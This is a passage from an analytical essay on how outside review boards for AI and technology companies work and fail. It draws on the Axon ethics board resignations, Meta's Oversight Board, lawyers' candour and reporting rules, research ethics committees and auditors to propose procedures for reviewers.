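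Less than three weeks later, an Axon employee emailed the board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, to say that the company was going ahead with the drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. A gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, a week earlier. Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reports that the board had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly urged the company to wait. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced the plan on 2 June in a press release that mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words down.

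Axon rejected its board's advice and also replaced the proposal the board had studied with a different one. The members had never evaluated drones in schools or the networks of live cameras that would guide them, and they had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance. Friedman told The Markup, in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), that the company's operating principles required it to consult the board before going public with a plan.

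Nine members of the Axon AI Ethics Board resigned on Monday 6 June. Their statement has nine signatures, though an Associated Press story that Sentinel Colorado carried in 2025 gives only eight resignations. Counts of the board's size range from eleven, in its first report, to thirteen, in Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). The members' statement records an 8–4 vote, which makes twelve voting members, and Friedman and colleagues also give twelve.

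Axon paused the project. The nine attributed this to their resignations, and MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) also places the resignations before the pause. WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* reports that the company had already backed down on the Sunday, a day before the resignations became public. Smith's statement about the pause mentions the members' withdrawal, so he evidently knew of it by then. The resignations probably helped cause the pause, but Smith was also facing widespread public criticism, and nobody can separate the two effects.

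Smith complained that the members had left before he could answer their technical questions. The complaint is weak because he had given them two days' notice of an announcement they begged him not to make. It would have been stronger if he had first offered to withdraw the announcement and let the board review the new plan. He defended the board's limited powers more convincingly. He told an online audience that he had chosen members who were sceptical of the police, and that if they could bind the company, he would have to balance them with more people who favoured the police, and the board would lose its purpose. This is a reasonable argument for an advisory board, but such a board is useful only if the company asks for its advice.

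### What followed at Axon

The remaining members did not continue, and the board disbanded. In September 2022 Axon created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The Markup reported a year later that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that neither its reports nor its operating principles were on the company's website. The old board's reports and references to the board had also disappeared from the site. Axon has since published the council's year-end report for 2023. The council examines only "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

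Axon paused its work on armed drones but did not give up the idea. Police Magazine reported at the time of the pause that Smith called a Taser drone in schools "an idea, not a product". In April 2023 the company still described "less-lethal robotic payloads" as something to explore, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. It had shipped no Taser drones by the time of its 2022–2023 annual report. In June 2026 the digital rights group EFF still referred to Axon's project as paused, but warned that another company, Campus Guardian Angel, would test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida that autumn. Those drones can crash into an attacker or shoot irritants. Axon moved further into drones in November 2026 with a $1.2 billion deal to become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to *Axon to become exclusive distributor of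 Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026).

The board's most important earlier success has also been partly reversed. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on watch lists. Axon's chief executive argues in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) that the technology has become much more accurate since 2019 and that the trial is research, not a launch. He says Axon is proceeding "with insights from" its new council, but does not disclose what the council advised. Friedman objected that Axon had not published its evaluations and that no elected body had debated the trial. Police had planned to end the trial in December, but in April 2026 Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) described it as still under way.

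The old board might have delayed the Edmonton trial or approved it on the new evidence. Either way, people who leave a board give up their influence over every later project as well as the one they object to. The nine who resigned got a quick pause on one product, and Axon then replaced them with a body less visible to outsiders, which is roughly what people who argue for staying would expect. Even so, the nine were probably right to leave. An advisory board can work only if the company consults it, and after June 2022 they had no good reason to expect that Axon would.

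### Three other resignations

Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Amazon, Facebook, Google and other technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016 to develop good practice with universities and civil society. Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on some facial recognition, which many members did not support. The partnership carried on with about 100 members, and no company visibly changed a product in response. Because Access Now had objected to a general lack of influence, outsiders had no particular decision to oppose.

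Resignation puts very little pressure on an owner who does not value the board's approval. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, made up of about 100 outside groups and experts, advised the company on matters such as harassment and child safety. Three members, Eirliani Abdul Rahman, Anne Collier and Lesley Podesta, resigned on 8 December 2022, six weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, citing evidence that users' safety was declining. Musk publicly accused them of having neglected child exploitation, although the council had no power over what Twitter removed. Four days after the resignations, Twitter dissolved the whole council by email, shortly before a scheduled meeting. The resignations therefore led to the remaining members losing their seats and did not change the policies that had prompted them.

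The third case involves a government agency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In November 2020 it consulted a committee of outside advisers about Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. One large trial had suggested a benefit and a second, nearly identical trial had not. The FDA asked whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten advisers voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds, reasoning that it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three advisers, Aaron Kesselheim, David Knopman and Joel Perlmutter, resigned within days.

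Over the next three years, the FDA narrowed the recommended use to people with mild disease, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Two congressional committees investigated the FDA's dealings with Biogen and found serious irregularities. Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024. The three advisers were not responsible for all of this. The initial price of $56,000 a year would have drawn attention anyway, and the 10–0 vote was already public. But their resignations alerted people who did not follow drug regulation that something unusual had happened, and Medicare and Congress had the power to act on it.

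In both the FDA and Axon cases, the decision-maker received an unfavourable answer and went ahead on grounds the reviewers had never considered. Those who resigned could point to a dated vote and a dated decision, so outsiders could check their complaint. Access Now and the Twitter members had real grievances, but outsiders would have found them harder to verify, and neither group had the support of an institution like Medicare.

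### Staff who resign

Staff departures, such as those of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson in 2026, differ from withdrawals by reviewers. Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years working at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports. He left two months before any of his equity vested, and his post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

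Coxon gave up the equity so that he could speak freely, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. But he had not approved Anthropic's models on anyone else's behalf, so customers lost no assurance when he left, and he could resign with a single post. A reviewer has more to do before resigning, because people who relied on the board need to know whether its past approvals still stand and who will examine the next model.

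### A procedure for leaving

A reviewer should start preparing to leave before she joins. She can ask the company to agree in writing to the conditions she needs, such as seeing each major product before the company announces it and approving any use of her name. The agreement should let her publish her reasons if she resigns. She should also write down, for herself or for the chair, what would make her go. A professor who decides in January to leave if the company bypasses the board twice in a year is less likely to excuse the second bypass in November. A person can also refuse to join, as Alessandro Acquisti did when he declined his seat on Google's external council in 2019.

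When the company breaks a condition, the reviewer should warn it privately in writing, saying what it did wrong and what would put it right. The warning should include a demand the company can meet, such as "You announced the product before we had reviewed it. Withdraw the announcement by Friday and give us four weeks." The company can't act on a general complaint like "I have lost confidence in management."

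The company then needs a fair chance to meet it. Two weeks might be reasonable for a missing report, and two days for a launch next Monday. She can skip this step if the harm would happen first or the company has already refused. Axon's members had pleaded with the company before the announcement, so it did have a chance, though a very short one. They might have got something more durable than a pause by setting a final deadline for a written promise to review the school plan with them. But after such an open breach, they had little reason to think Axon would keep a second promise.

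A reviewer who leaves should publish a truthful account of what the board reviewed, what it advised, what the company did and which condition the company broke. The Axon statement is a good model because it includes facts that weaken the members' case. The members wrote that they had always known they were only advisers, that Axon had rejected their advice before, and that they had sometimes influenced the company, so readers can see why this episode was different. A reviewer who has no evidence of danger should say so, because people will otherwise assume that a safety expert who resigns has seen something terrible.

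A reviewer's duty of confidentiality continues after she leaves, except in the rare cases where she would be justified in breaking it as a member, but it need not stop her from speaking publicly. The nine former Axon members had all signed non-disclosure agreements, and their 2023 report discussed only product information that Axon had already made public. They still published the arguments on both sides, the vote and the full set of safeguards, which other companies and legislatures considering armed drones can now use.

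A reviewer who resigns should give her successor a list of unfinished reviews, unanswered questions and warnings that the company has not acted on, and return her documents to the board, not to management. If she asked for a 100-hour test before resigning and nobody else knows about the request, the team may never run it. The company should remove her name from its materials within a few days and stop citing her earlier approvals as if she still stood behind the product.

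### When a depleted board must stop

The resignations left Axon's board with three of its twelve members. Whether a board this small may still vote depends on how its charter defines a quorum. If a quorum is half of the members currently in office, two people would be enough, and they could approve a product that eight of the twelve had opposed. A better rule is to require half of the full membership, in which case the board would need six members and could not vote.

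A board that loses too many members can lose its authority to act. The US National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers, is meant to have five members. For more than two years from the start of 2008, it had only two, and they decided nearly 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the two had lacked the authority to decide them. People who had relied on those decisions could no longer be sure they would stand.

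Even if it still has enough members, an AI board should stop issuing approvals on a subject when it has lost its only expert on it. If a majority has resigned in protest, the board should stop issuing approvals altogether until somebody independent has examined why they resigned. The remaining members can still collect evidence, answer questions from staff and warn of urgent dangers, but they should not give the company a verdict that outsiders would mistake for that of the full board.

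This rule creates a problem for releases that need the board's approval. Management gains by driving members out if releases can go ahead whenever the board is unable to act, but if every release must wait indefinitely, a few members can stop the company's business by leaving together. The company could hold the release for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while someone other than management appoints temporary members. If that fails, an outside assessor could review the most urgent cases. Releases that might pose a catastrophic risk should wait until the board can act again, however long that takes.

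### Threats to resign

A credible threat to leave can make a company listen, but a reviewer can misuse it. Suppose a board of nine votes 8–1 to approve a model with an added filter. The dissenter, its best-known member, announces that she will resign publicly unless the company also delays the launch by two months. The company fears the headlines and agrees. She now has a veto, which the charter gives no member, and her eight colleagues have learned that threatening to resign works better than arguing.

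In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes warnings from threats. Someone who gives a warning tells others what she would do anyway, while someone who makes a threat commits herself to something she would rather not do, in order to change their behaviour. A reviewer who is considering resignation can ask whether she would still resign if she knew it would not delay the launch. If so, she is giving a warning and her colleagues are better off knowing in advance; otherwise she is making a threat and using the board's reputation to bargain.

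It is not always clear whether reviewers who threaten to withdraw are acting on conscience or applying pressure. The two members of the European Commission's expert group who threatened to withdraw over a passage on long-term risks may sincerely have been unwilling to sign something they thought mistaken. But their threat was weak evidence that the passage was wrong. A published minority opinion would have let them reject the passage while the other members kept it.

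Boards can discourage the misuse of resignation threats without banning them, since a ban would only lead members to hint at resigning. Members could agree to reserve resignation for broken promises, concealed evidence and grave dangers, and to accept losing an ordinary vote. They could vote on the merits before anyone mentions leaving, and record any later change of vote and the reason. A member who resigns the night before a vote to deprive the board of a quorum should have to explain why to her colleagues in writing. Even if she had a good reason, such as a file that arrived too late to read, she could have asked for more time instead.

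## How far courts and lawyers are a model

Judges and lawmakers have worked for centuries on problems that AI review boards are only now facing, such as what to do when a judge owns shares in one of the parties or when only one side appears. Companies have borrowed some of their solutions, and sometimes their legal terms. But a company that likens its board to a court may be claiming trust the board has not earned. There is a similar risk when a project team thinks of itself as a defence lawyer, because it may claim too much freedom.

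### What gives a court its authority

Several features of a court help explain why the loser usually obeys. Public officials or voters choose the judge, rather than the parties. She keeps her post even if her ruling angers the government. She can order people to produce evidence and punish them if they refuse. The parties want opposite results, so each looks for weaknesses in the other's case. She explains her decision, a higher court can correct it, and officials will enforce it, by taking money from the loser's bank account if necessary.

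These features depend on one another. If a judge could not compel evidence, her reasons would cover only what the parties chose to show her, and a higher court reading them could easily miss the omissions.

### Facebook's "supreme court"

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to copy a court. Hertie School's *Metaphors matter* (2021) traces the idea to Noah Feldman, a law professor who suggested a "Supreme Court for Facebook" in January 2018. That April, Mark Zuckerberg told an interviewer that he could imagine a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", made up of people who did not work for the company. Klonick's *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020) describes how Zuckerberg's staff spent about the next year designing the board. Klonick had access to the design team and took no money from Facebook.

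The procedure of Facebook's Oversight Board looks a lot like a court appeal. A user must first exhaust Facebook's internal appeals. If the board takes the case, five members consider a written file containing the user's statement and the company's reasons. They decide by majority, explain the decision and may publish dissents. The full board must approve the decision, and Facebook then has seven days to carry it out.

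Facebook's oversight board is less like a court where the company's own power is at stake. Klonick points out that the board has to apply Facebook's content rules, which Facebook can rewrite, and that most changes to the board's bylaws need Facebook's consent. This control gives Facebook much less to fear from an independent board than a defendant has to fear from an independent judge.

*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) compares the board to courts under authoritarian rulers. Such a ruler may let judges decide ordinary cases independently, which reassures investors and deflects blame, but keeps them away from anything important to the regime. Meta's board likewise cannot review the company's advertising decisions or how widely its systems spread a post. Its rulings on posts are "binding" under its charter, but the charter provides no way to enforce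 them.

The board also lacks a court's power to compel evidence. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven and part of two others. The board's inquiries included cross-check, a system that protected influential users' posts from mistaken removal. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) notes that the system's problems became prominent only after the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal documents.

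In the Trump case, the board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date, and gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Courts often send a question back to the original decision-maker, so this was not improper, but Douek sees a pattern of avoiding the hardest questions. She had earlier argued in *Facebook's 'Oversight Board'* that public reasoning could help people accept rules they disagree with. By 2024 she thought the board had not properly explained the view of free speech behind its rulings.

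Cowls, Darius and colleagues (2024), in *Constitutional metaphors*, trace how the "supreme court" label for Meta's Oversight Board spread, and treat it as one of several devices that simplify the question of who should govern online speech. The Hertie School post calls the label deeply misleading and says it helps Facebook's public relations. Defenders of the board have a good reply in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, which observes that international human rights courts also depend on the consent and continued support of the governments that created them and face far more complaints than they can hear. The board was then issuing only 12 to 16 decisions a year.

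A body can depend on the consent of those it judges and still act like a court, as human rights courts do. But many governments share control of a human rights court, so no single defendant can rewrite its rules. Meta, by contrast, founded and funds its Oversight Board and is the defendant in every case.

The table compares Meta's board with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back AI models but which few people would call a court.

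| Feature of a court | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Public appointment | No. Meta appoints the trustees who appoint members | No. Members come from the nonprofit's board |
| Secure tenure | Partly. Members serve up to three three-year terms, and trustees cannot remove them for their decisions | Unclear. California's agreement protects the committee's power to halt releases more clearly than its members' seats |
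| Compulsory evidence | No | Partly. The chair receives what the company's directors receive |
| Opposed parties | Partly. The user and Meta both submit statements | No. It hears mostly from management |
| Published reasons | Yes, with dissents | No |
| Appeal to another body | No | None known |
| Enforcement | Meta has promised to comply | California could go to court over the agreement |

Meta's board has the more court-like procedure, but the committee has stronger legal backing. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) compares Meta's board with the bodies that European Union countries certify to settle disputes between users and platforms. Those bodies have public authorisation, which Meta's board lacks, but they cannot impose a binding settlement under the EU's Digital Services Act. An outsider therefore can't infer which of the seven features a body has from a label such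 as "court" or "certified".

AI boards probably need the power to compel evidence more than any other missing feature. A release board also has to predict harm before there is a victim to complain, so it cannot wait for someone to bring a dispute and then rely on the parties to investigate it, as an American trial judge does. An investigating judge in France is a better model, because she directs the inquiry herself and must look for evidence on both sides. A board that worked this way would need its own investigators.

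### May a project team argue like a lawyer?

A product manager preparing a file for the board might reason as follows:

1. A lawyer may present only her client's side of a case.
2. A project team stands in the same position towards its project as a lawyer does towards her client.
3. Therefore the team may show the board only the favourable evidence.

Lawyers may argue one side, but within limits that the manager has probably overlooked. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, one state's version, forbids a lawyer to lie to the court or offer evidence she knows to be false. She must cite binding legal authority against her client if the other side has missed it. If she learns that her own witness lied about something important, she must first urge her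 client to correct it, then tell the court if nothing else will repair the damage. The other side can usually demand documents, and in an American criminal case the prosecutor must disclose evidence that helps the defendant.

Even within these limits, one-sided advocacy needs a justification. In *The adversary system excuse* (2007), the legal philosopher David Luban examines the usual one, that a lawyer who helps a client do something harmful is only playing her part in a system that needs partisans on both sides. Luban quotes the Victorian philosopher William Whewell, who thought that a lawyer who put professional rules above moral ones sold "not only [her] skill and learning" but herself to her client.

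In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), Luban sets out what a lawyer must show to excuse a harmful act by appeal to her role. The act must follow from a duty of the role, the duty must be essential to the role, the role must be essential to the adversary system, and the system must be good. Luban finds the last step weak. He argues that the adversary system works tolerably well and would be disruptive to replace, but that nobody has shown it finds the truth better than the alternatives. He thinks this is enough to excuse ordinary partisanship but not serious harm to other people. He makes more allowance for criminal defence, where one person faces the power of the state.

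The project team cannot use even the weak form of this excuse. It has no opponent to present what it leaves out, and if the executive who makes the final decision also wants the launch, there is no neutral judge either. Luban's chain of justification fails at the step from the role to the system, because there is no adversarial system that needs a partisan.

The comparison between a team and a lawyer also fails because the engineers built the model and ran the tests, which makes them closer to witnesses than to advocates. The ABA's rules generally bar a lawyer from acting as advocate at a trial where she is likely to be a necessary witness. The team also has its own work to defend, and the worst that can happen is that the project is delayed or cancelled, not that someone goes to prison.

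Suppose the team has 20 test results, 14 reassuring and six alarming. If two opposed parties can both see all the results, the board will probably hear about all 20. If only the team appears, the board may see only the 14 reassuring ones. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts identified an exception in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A decision-maker who knows what evidence exists can assume the worst about anything missing, which gives even a partisan a reason to disclose it. This works only if the team cannot fake the results and the board knows about all 20 tests.

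### Hearings with one side absent

Lawyers already have a rule for the team's situation. Sometimes a court has to act without hearing the other side, for example when a woman asks for an emergency order to keep a violent man away from her home. Lawyers call this an *ex parte* hearing. A lawyer can ordinarily leave the other side's case to the other side, but in an ex parte hearing ABA Model Rule 3.3(d), which Nebraska has adopted, requires her to tell the judge every material fact she knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". As *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains, the judge depends entirely on that one lawyer for the facts.

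Most AI release reviews are *ex parte* in this sense. The hospital patients whom a model might endanger are absent and don't know the review is happening. The project team should therefore give the board all 20 results, including the six it would like to explain away, though it can still argue that those six don't matter.

A duty of candour can fail if nobody checks whether it is met. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained secret orders from a court that hears such applications without the target present. The orders let it monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's election campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the four applications contained at least 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian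 intelligence officers. In 2015 Congress had allowed the court to appoint independent lawyers, but mainly for cases that raise new or significant legal questions, so routine applications still went unopposed.

Rule 3.3(d) covers only facts "known to the lawyer". Under a similar rule for AI, a team that suspects its model will fail a 48-hour test could skip the test and have nothing to disclose. An AI board should therefore also list the tests that every team must run.

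*The Ethics of the Adversary System* objects more broadly that stronger duties to promote the truth would make litigation less accurate. One problem is that not everyone would comply. If two teams each have six alarming results and only the honest team reports them, the board may delay the honest team's model and approve the other. A duty of candour therefore works best alongside automatic test logs, which let the board see results that a team has not reported.

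The duty should also last longer than a lawyer's. A lawyer must correct false evidence until the case and any appeals are over, even if she has withdrawn from it, as the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* explains. People may use an AI model for years after its review, so an engineer who discovers that a test result was wrong should tell the board if anyone still relies on the approval.

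### Reporting up, leaving and "noisy withdrawal"

A company's lawyer works for the company, not for the executive who gives her instructions. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.13* (2022), if she knows that an executive is breaking the law, or a legal duty to the company, in a way likely to injure the company substantially, she must normally take the matter to higher authority, and to the board of directors if necessary. If the directors insist on a clear violation of law, or fail to deal with it, she may disclose the matter outside the company, but only if she reasonably believes that substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain. She may reveal only what is needed to prevent that injury. If she thinks the company dismissed her for reporting, she must make sure that its highest authority hears about the dismissal.

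This rule varies by jurisdiction. California used to permit lawyers to report misconduct to higher authorities within the organization and now requires it, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *New Reporting Up Requirements for Attorneys Representing Organizations*. The D.C. Bar explains that the D.C. version does not adopt the broader permission to report outside the organization. The ABA's general rule on confidentiality allows any lawyer to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, whoever the victim is.

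Under Model Rule 1.16, a lawyer must withdraw if continuing would make her break the law or the professional rules. She may also withdraw for several other reasons, such as when her client persists in conduct she reasonably believes is criminal or insists on something she finds repugnant. In a court case she may need the judge's permission. When she withdraws, she has to give her client reasonable notice, hand over the client's papers and allow the client time to find another lawyer.

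The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has stricter rules for lawyers who represent public companies before it. Congress ordered them in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) summarises these rules, known as Part 205. A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation must report it to the chief legal officer, who must look into it. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to a committee of independent directors or the full board. Part 205 allows her to tell the SEC in some circumstances but does not require it.

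The SEC had proposed to go further. If the directors ignored an outside lawyer's report and a serious violation was continuing or about to happen, she would have had to resign and notify the SEC within one business day, saying only that she had left for "professional considerations". She would also have had to disown any tainted document filed with the SEC. A lawyer on the company's staff could have kept her job but would still have had to disown the document (Mondaq, 2002). People called this "noisy withdrawal" because the lawyer signals that something is wrong without revealing what it is.

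Supporters, including the law professors Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002), thought that reporting up would fail without such a step because directors could ignore the report. More commenters opposed it than supported it. Some doubted that the SEC had the authority to require it, or feared conflict with state ethics rules. Others predicted that executives would stop inviting lawyers to meetings where they might learn something. In 2003 the SEC asked for views on a milder version, in which the company would report the lawyer's departure, but it adopted neither version.

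Even a notice with no details can be informative if a rule limits when people may send it. Suppose 100 reviewers each work at a different AI company, and four of the companies have ignored a serious danger. Three of the reviewers at those four companies resign, and so do ten of the other 96, for ordinary reasons such as a new job. The chance that a resignation came from a company that ignored a danger is then about 23% (3 in 13). Now suppose a rule allows reviewers to send a formal notice only when directors have ignored a serious danger. If three of the four reviewers send one correctly and two of the other 96 send one by mistake, the chance rises to 60% (3 in 5).

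The milder version seems better suited to AI. It could require a company to tell a regulator within a few days that a reviewer had left under this rule, and let the reviewer contact the regulator herself if the company did not. She would not have to choose between staying silent and breaking her confidentiality agreement. Exclusion from meetings is a more serious worry with AI companies than it was with companies that needed lawyers to file their accounts, because an AI company can often do without an outside reviewer. The rule would work best where a law already requires the review.

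Unlike lawyers, reviewers have no client and no licence. Lawyers can rarely take concerns to outsiders, mainly because they owe loyalty to their clients. Reviewers serve the purpose of the review, so they can reasonably have more freedom to do so. But nobody can disbar them for breaking the rules, and they have no professional body to cite when the company presses them to bend those rules. Their contracts or the board's charter has to supply both the penalty and the authority they can cite.

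| Lawyers' rule | How far it suits an AI reviewer |
|---|---|
| Take a serious problem to higher authority, up to the directors | Well, if some of those directors had no part in the decision |
| The chief legal officer must look into the report | Well, with a named executive and a deadline in days |
| Go outside only over a clear violation of law that would injure the company | Badly. Many AI dangers are legal and fall on strangers |
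| Tell the directors about a dismissal or withdrawal | Well. The board's other members should hear too |
| Ask the judge's permission to leave a case | Badly, because a reviewer who cannot leave lends her name against her will |
| Give notice and hand over papers | Well, though the papers should go to the board |

### Paying someone to argue against release

If the problem with release reviews is that no one argues against release, a company could pay a small team to do so. The team would receive the same file as the project team, run its own tests and argue before the board that the model should not be released.

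*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, gives a good economic argument for having two investigators look for evidence on one side each, as courts do, instead of having one look on both sides. If the company pays a single investigator according to the decision she brings about, finding good evidence both for and against a release may leave her unrewarded, because the two may cancel out. She may therefore stop looking after the first discovery. Two advocates don't have this conflict, so both keep searching.

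Opponents also distort the evidence. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes an experiment in which law students investigated an invented case. Those who represented one party searched harder when the early facts went against them, but the evidence then looked more evenly balanced than it was. A determined opponent could make a safe model look doubtful in the same way. The experiments on devil's advocates also suggest that a board may discount objections from people whose job is to object.

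How the team is paid therefore matters a great deal, because members who earn a bonus for every release they block will exaggerate the faults they find. It would be better to pay them a salary and judge them on whether the faults they report are real and important. The duty to disclose unfavourable evidence should apply to them too, so that a tester who tries 500 attacks and succeeds with one has to report the other 499. They should answer to the board, since a product manager who controlled their budget could choose a weak opponent.

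An opponent of this kind is probably worthwhile for a model that might cause a catastrophe, but excessive for a minor update. It supplies only one of the missing features. If the executive who decides has already promised investors a launch, she may go ahead even after hearing a better argument against it.

### What a board can take from courts

Some court rules can work in bodies that have no judge, client or opponent. The easiest for a review board to adopt is the recusal rule, which requires a judge to step aside when she has a stake in the case. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009), the chief executive of a coal company had spent $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court while the company prepared to appeal a $50 million verdict. The judge joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict. The US Supreme Court held that he should have stepped aside, without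 finding that he was actually biased.

That reasoning, applied strictly, could disqualify every board member whom the company under review appointed. Courts have a "rule of necessity" for similar situations, which lets a judge hear a case when every possible judge has the same conflict. The rule might excuse a board for having company appointees, but it would not excuse a member who owns shares in the company, because someone without shares could take her place.

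Notice means telling people what question the board will decide, and when, early enough for them to respond. A company can do this without revealing a model's design. It could announce that in three weeks the board will consider whether to let a model operate hospital software unsupervised, and invite hospitals to comment. Douek describes how Meta's board receives comments on its cases from civil liberties groups, United Nations officials and police forces. For an unannounced model, the board could consult a few hospital safety officers under a confidentiality agreement.

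A hearing lets the affected side answer the particular evidence against its position. The safety officers might point out that the tests assumed a nurse would check every instruction, but night wards often have nobody free to do so. The company and any manager whom the board suspects of hiding a test are affected sides too. The manager should hear the accusation and answer it before the board makes a finding about her, though the release can wait in the meantime.

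In its written reasons, the board should then address what these people said. If the safety officers warned about night wards and the board approved the model anyway, it should explain why, perhaps because the company agreed to switch the system off when no nurse is available. The hospitals can check whether the company does this.

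## How far research ethics committees, auditors and professions are a model

The work of research ethics committees and auditors is closer to AI review than a judge's work is. An ethics committee decides whether a risky project may start, and an auditor examines a company's claims on behalf of people who cannot check them. Medicine is a looser comparison, but writers on AI ethics often make it because doctors are supposed to put the patient first even when no one is watching.

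### Research ethics committees

American IRBs grew out of a scandal in Tuskegee, Alabama, where government researchers watched the course of syphilis in hundreds of Black men between 1932 and 1972 and left them untreated, even after penicillin became available. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The main rules today are in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulation that many other federal agencies share. It covers research on human subjects that one of these agencies conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and a university that skips IRB review may not spend federal money on the study. The Food and Drug Administration has a parallel rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, so a drug company that pays for its own trial also needs an IRB's approval.

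The HHS regulation gives an IRB powers that few AI boards have:

- It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse. Senior officials can stop a study that the IRB has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not.
- If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond.
- Researchers need its approval before they change a study, except to remove an immediate danger. It can suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm.

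An IRB needs at least five members, but only one has to come from outside the institution, so it can be almost as internal as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The important difference is that an institution's managers cannot legally overrule an IRB's refusal, while OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group.

These powers protect a narrow group of people. The regulation defines a human subject as a living individual from whom a researcher obtains information about that individual through interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the researcher uses. Suppose a university pays 40 volunteers to attack a copy of a hospital's network with the help of an unreleased model. The IRB will ask whether the volunteers understood what they agreed to and who can see their results. If the model triples the number of successful attacks, its release would endanger patients in real hospitals.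 But those patients are not subjects, because no researcher has collected information about them. The release is not research either, because the company releasing the model is selling a product rather than conducting a systematic investigation to produce generalizable knowledge.

Even if an IRB member raised the danger to patients, Section 46.111 of the regulation directs the committee to disregard it as one of the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings. The same paragraph lets the IRB count the importance of the expected knowledge in the study's favour. In the example, the IRB can credit the study with revealing how dangerous the model is, but it cannot hold against the study the chance that attackers will learn from the published results.

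There is a good case for this exclusion in ordinary research. The regulation lists effects on public policy as an example of long-range effects, and a committee that could weigh them might refuse a study of drug laws because its members disliked the likely conclusions. An AI board with an unlimited mandate could similarly block a useful model because most of its members oppose automation. A charter can reduce this danger by listing the public harms the board may consider, such as help with attacks on hospitals, and leaving broader political questions to legislatures.

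Even without the exclusion, an IRB would not be a release board. IRBs protect subjects largely through informed consent, and volunteers can usually leave a study. But a hospital's patients cannot consent to a model's release or withdraw from its effects. A release board therefore has to decide how much risk people may bear without their consent, which IRBs mostly avoid deciding.

An AI company could write an IRB's powers into its charter, but it would lack the outside pressure that makes institutions submit to review. Universities submit because they need federal grants, and drug companies because they need permission to sell their products. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which covers the social risks that IRBs leave out, also relies on a funder that withholds grants. A frontier developer that raises its money privately has no such funder. Governments could apply some pressure as customers.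 Brundage and colleagues recommend that they make audits a condition of buying frontier AI, especially for health and defence, though this would influence a developer only as far as it wanted the contracts.

### Auditors before and after Enron

An auditor compares a company's accounts with standards that the company did not write. If a company sells three years of software service for $30 million and reports the whole sum as revenue in the first year, the auditor can point to the rule the company broke. An AI assessor who thinks a 3% failure rate is too high usually has no comparable rule. The threshold comes from the developer's framework or the assessor's judgement, and the developer can dispute either. Kalkar and colleagues want a standards body to separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably from those they cannot. Evaluators should also be free to conclude that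 the evidence is insufficient, so that a company would not gain by withholding it.

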